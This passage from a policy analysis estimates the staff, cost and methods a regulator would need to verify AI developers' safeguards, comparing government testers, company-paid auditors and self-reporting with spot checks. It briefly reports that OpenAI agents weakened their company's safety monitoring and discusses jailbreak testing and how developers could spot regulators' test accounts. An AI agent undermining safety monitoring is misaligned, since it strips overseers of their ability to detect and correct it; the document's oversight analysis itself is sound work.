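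The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models since 2023. Its reported work on Fable 5's safeguards took place before launch. The EU's AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 employees, but they included lawyers, economists and policy staff, and testing is only part of its work. That year it also sought contractors to help assess models' risks, at a cost of about €9 million. The office's inspection powers were due to begin only in August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

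BIS makes nearly all its checks after delivery, whereas the AI testing bodies seem to concentrate on American models before release. To check whether safeguards still hold after a conditional approval, the testing bodies would have to return to the same models regularly.

### The skills each check needs

The regulator needs different specialists for each of the four checks. Confirming a model's identity requires people who understand cryptography and the security features of AI chips. Checking its configuration requires software engineers who can trace every route from a customer to the model and recognize a changed setting.

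Testing whether the safeguards work is the hardest part of an inspection to staff. The team needs people who can find jailbreaks and people who can judge whether the model's answers would help an attacker. Someone who is good at tricking chatbots may not know whether a laboratory protocol would work. The team also needs a statistician to plan the tests.

Checking recipients is closer to ordinary investigation. BIS agents already know how to look for false addresses, front companies and customers whose orders make little sense, though they would need help reading account logs. An inspection team could therefore combine BIS investigators with CAISI testers. This should be possible because both agencies are part of the Commerce Department.

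### A low and a high estimate of the workload

To estimate the staff needed, suppose every leading American developer has a conditional approval. The regulator fully tests each new release, runs a shorter test whenever the developer changes a safeguard, and periodically inspects records of accounts and access to the weights.

The low case has five developers. These are the companies that signed the White House accord, except Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. The high case has ten, to allow for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and for new competitors. Anthropic launched three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, or about seven a year, so four and eight releases a year are reasonable lower and upper limits. It also announced two classifier changes to Fable 5 before replacing it with Fable 5.1.

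There is less evidence about how long a test takes. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours, or roughly nine working days, on one kind of attack against Fable 5.1. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's launch. The estimate for a full test is 20 to 60 days. The figures for shorter tests and inspections are guesses.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
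| Developers | 5 | 10 |
| Releases per developer each year | 4 | 8 |
| Tester-days for each full test | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguard changes per release | 2 | 4 |
| Tester-days to re-test each change | 3 | 10 |
| Record inspections per developer each year | 2 | 4 |
| Tester-days per inspection | 10 | 20 |
| **Total tester-days per year** | **620** | **8,800** |
| **Testers needed** | **4** | **59** |
| **Yearly cost** | **$1.9 million** | **$27 million** |

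In the high case, 80 releases need 4,800 tester-days, 320 safeguard changes need 3,200 and 40 inspections need 800. The estimate assumes that each tester spends 150 days a year on these tests and the rest on building new tests, training, paperwork and leave. The cost is based on IFP's figures but leaves out managers and support staff. At IFP's ratio of one manager or support worker for every six to ten technical employees, the high case would need six to ten more people.

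CAISI could probably manage the low case now. That case requires 20 full tests a year, and CAISI has averaged slightly fewer since 2023, with about 40 evaluations in total. The high case would need around twice CAISI's probable staff and would use up the entire $27 million that the administration requested for CAISI for fiscal 2027, leaving no money for the center's other work, including tests of Chinese models.

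The full tests account for more than half of the high total, so the regulator could save most by limiting them to the releases that need them. If half of the releases had a ten-day test instead of a 60-day one, the regulator would need about 13 fewer testers. It could safely use the shorter test for a small update that performed well on it, but not for a model that is much better at hacking.

A single approval would be far easier to monitor. Monitoring one developer like Anthropic would take 124 tester-days a year in the low case, which is less than one person's work, and 880 in the high case, or about six people's. So if nobody has checked the June commitments, the government can't plausibly blame a lack of staff.

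### What is easier than in export control

With five to ten developers to oversee, an inspector could get to know one company's products well. BIS officers rarely can, because they check many unrelated companies across dozens of countries. Remote testing also avoids the travel and the rushed week of visits.

Automation also helps. A program can send thousands of test requests overnight, and another model can sort the answers so that people read only the doubtful ones. Much of BIS's work is still manual. According to the Senate subcommittee, BIS staff estimated in 2022 that they spent about 80 percent of their time looking for relevant data and 20 percent analyzing it. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by requiring developers to send logs and notices of changes in a standard format.

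### What is harder

AI developers work much faster than export licensing officials. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, the same amount of time that passed between Fable 5's return on July 1, 2026, and the release of Fable 5.1. A regulator that needed two months to arrange and report a test of Fable 5 would have finished just as its replacement was released.

Skilled testers are also hard to hire. IFP bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and says that senior researchers would have to be paid more because AI companies compete for them. CAISI has lost staff and has had no permanent director since its last one resigned.

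Computing could cost more than IFP allows. Its formula leaves about $1.8 million for computing in the high case, or $4,500 for each of the 400 full and short tests. That is plenty for a set of short questions, but a test of whether a model can break into a network may run for hours and need many repetitions. If the average test cost $20,000, the computing bill would be $8 million. Anthropic has offered computing power for government testing, which would help with tests that the company knows about. The regulator should pay for its unannounced tests itself, because Anthropic could easily recognize an account that runs on its credit.

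IFP expects that many tests can run for years before they need major updates. This may be true of tests of what a model can do, but tests of safeguards probably need new prompts much more often.

### Government testers

Government testers don't depend on the developer for income, so they have less reason than a hired firm to soften a bad result. They can use secret prompts and classified knowledge of real attacks, and can compare companies by giving them all the same test. NIST reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to see how much damage an attacker could do by getting past the safeguards.

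The UK institute's record suggests that a well-funded government team can find problems that companies miss. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because its findings could be confidential, but the list is good evidence of the UK team's skill.

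The main objection is that politicians can interfere. The White House removed a new CAISI director after four days in April 2026, and Transformer reports that officials did so partly because they disliked Anthropic, his former employer. In a November Associated Press story, two former officials said that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government could exaggerate a failed test if it dislikes the developer, or hide the failure if it wants the model on the market.

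Supporters of government testing reply that Congress could protect the testers by writing their role into law. One bill before the House would do this for CAISI and raise its authorized funding to $20 million. Such a law would make the center harder to abolish, but it wouldn't stop officials from delaying an inconvenient report. A fixed deadline for publishing every test result, with only the dangerous details removed, would help more. A developer that fails a test should also be able to have another laboratory repeat it.

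### Auditors paid by the company

Private testing firms can pay more than the government and hire specialists for short jobs. Several already work for AI developers, so they know the products. The developer would also pay for the testing, which seems fair because it earns the money from the model.

An auditor may go easy on a company that can hire someone else next year. The problem could be worse in AI than in accounting because a testing firm may have only a few possible customers. The favorable audit of Facebook's privacy program during the Cambridge Analytica affair illustrates this risk.

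Better evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did.

The researchers then randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a different system. Each factory had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

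The experiment answers much of the objection, because the companies still had auditors but could no longer choose or pay them directly. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Auditing an AI safeguard also takes more judgment than measuring smoke, so a lazy auditor would be harder to catch. Even so, random assignment and repeat tests are cheap enough that a regulator should probably require both.

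The White House accord lets each company hire its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide independent funding. This would be closer than the accord to the system that worked in Gujarat. Transformer reports that a draft House bill would have CAISI license and oversee auditors, but developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. A conditional approval could require the developer either to fix a serious problem or to explain to the regulator why it disagreed.

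### Self-reporting with spot checks

Self-reporting costs the government least and can cover events that outsiders can't see. For example, an outside tester would probably never have discovered that OpenAI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Developers also know about every change to a classifier on the day they make it.

A company that polices itself can leave out bad news. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies heavily on exporters to police themselves. A Senate subcommittee found that BIS set no specific requirements for chipmakers' compliance programs and didn't require outside reviews of them, while American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. This doesn't prove that the companies ignored the rules, because ordinary chips can pass through several distributors before they reach Russia, but it is a reason to be wary of self-policing. The developer of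 a hosted model has much more control over its product, so it has fewer excuses for violations.

Spot checks can make false reports riskier for a developer. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, reports 32 safeguard changes to Heron in a year and gives false test results for three of them. If the regulator re-tests eight changes at random and recognizes any false result among them, it has a 59 percent chance of catching at least one. With 16 re-tests, the chance rises to 89 percent. Those odds would deter many companies if the penalty were large.

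However, random spot checks would miss any change that Larkfield didn't report. To find those changes, the regulator would still need to send regular test requests from accounts that Larkfield doesn't recognize. Self-reporting with spot checks therefore works best for routine changes and would be a poor way to check a new model with much more dangerous abilities.

### Dividing the work

A regulator can combine these methods. Larkfield could report every safeguard change and run the short tests itself. Auditors assigned by the regulator and paid from a common pool funded by developers could run the full tests and inspect the records. Government staff could repeat a fifth of all this work and spend half a day each week on unannounced tests of each developer's main model.

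In the high case, this would cut the government's work from 8,800 tester-days a year to about 2,020. The government would need 14 testers and about $6 million, roughly half of CAISI's current funding. The auditors would do 5,600 days of work, equivalent to 37 full-time testers. At government rates, that would cost about $1.7 million per developer. Private firms would probably charge more, but a company with the money to train a leading model can afford it.

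The government should do the most sensitive inspection work itself, such as tests that need classified information and visits after a suspected theft of model weights. It should also do the first full test of any model that is much more capable than earlier ones, since neither the developer nor a hired auditor should decide alone whether the model's safeguards are good enough.
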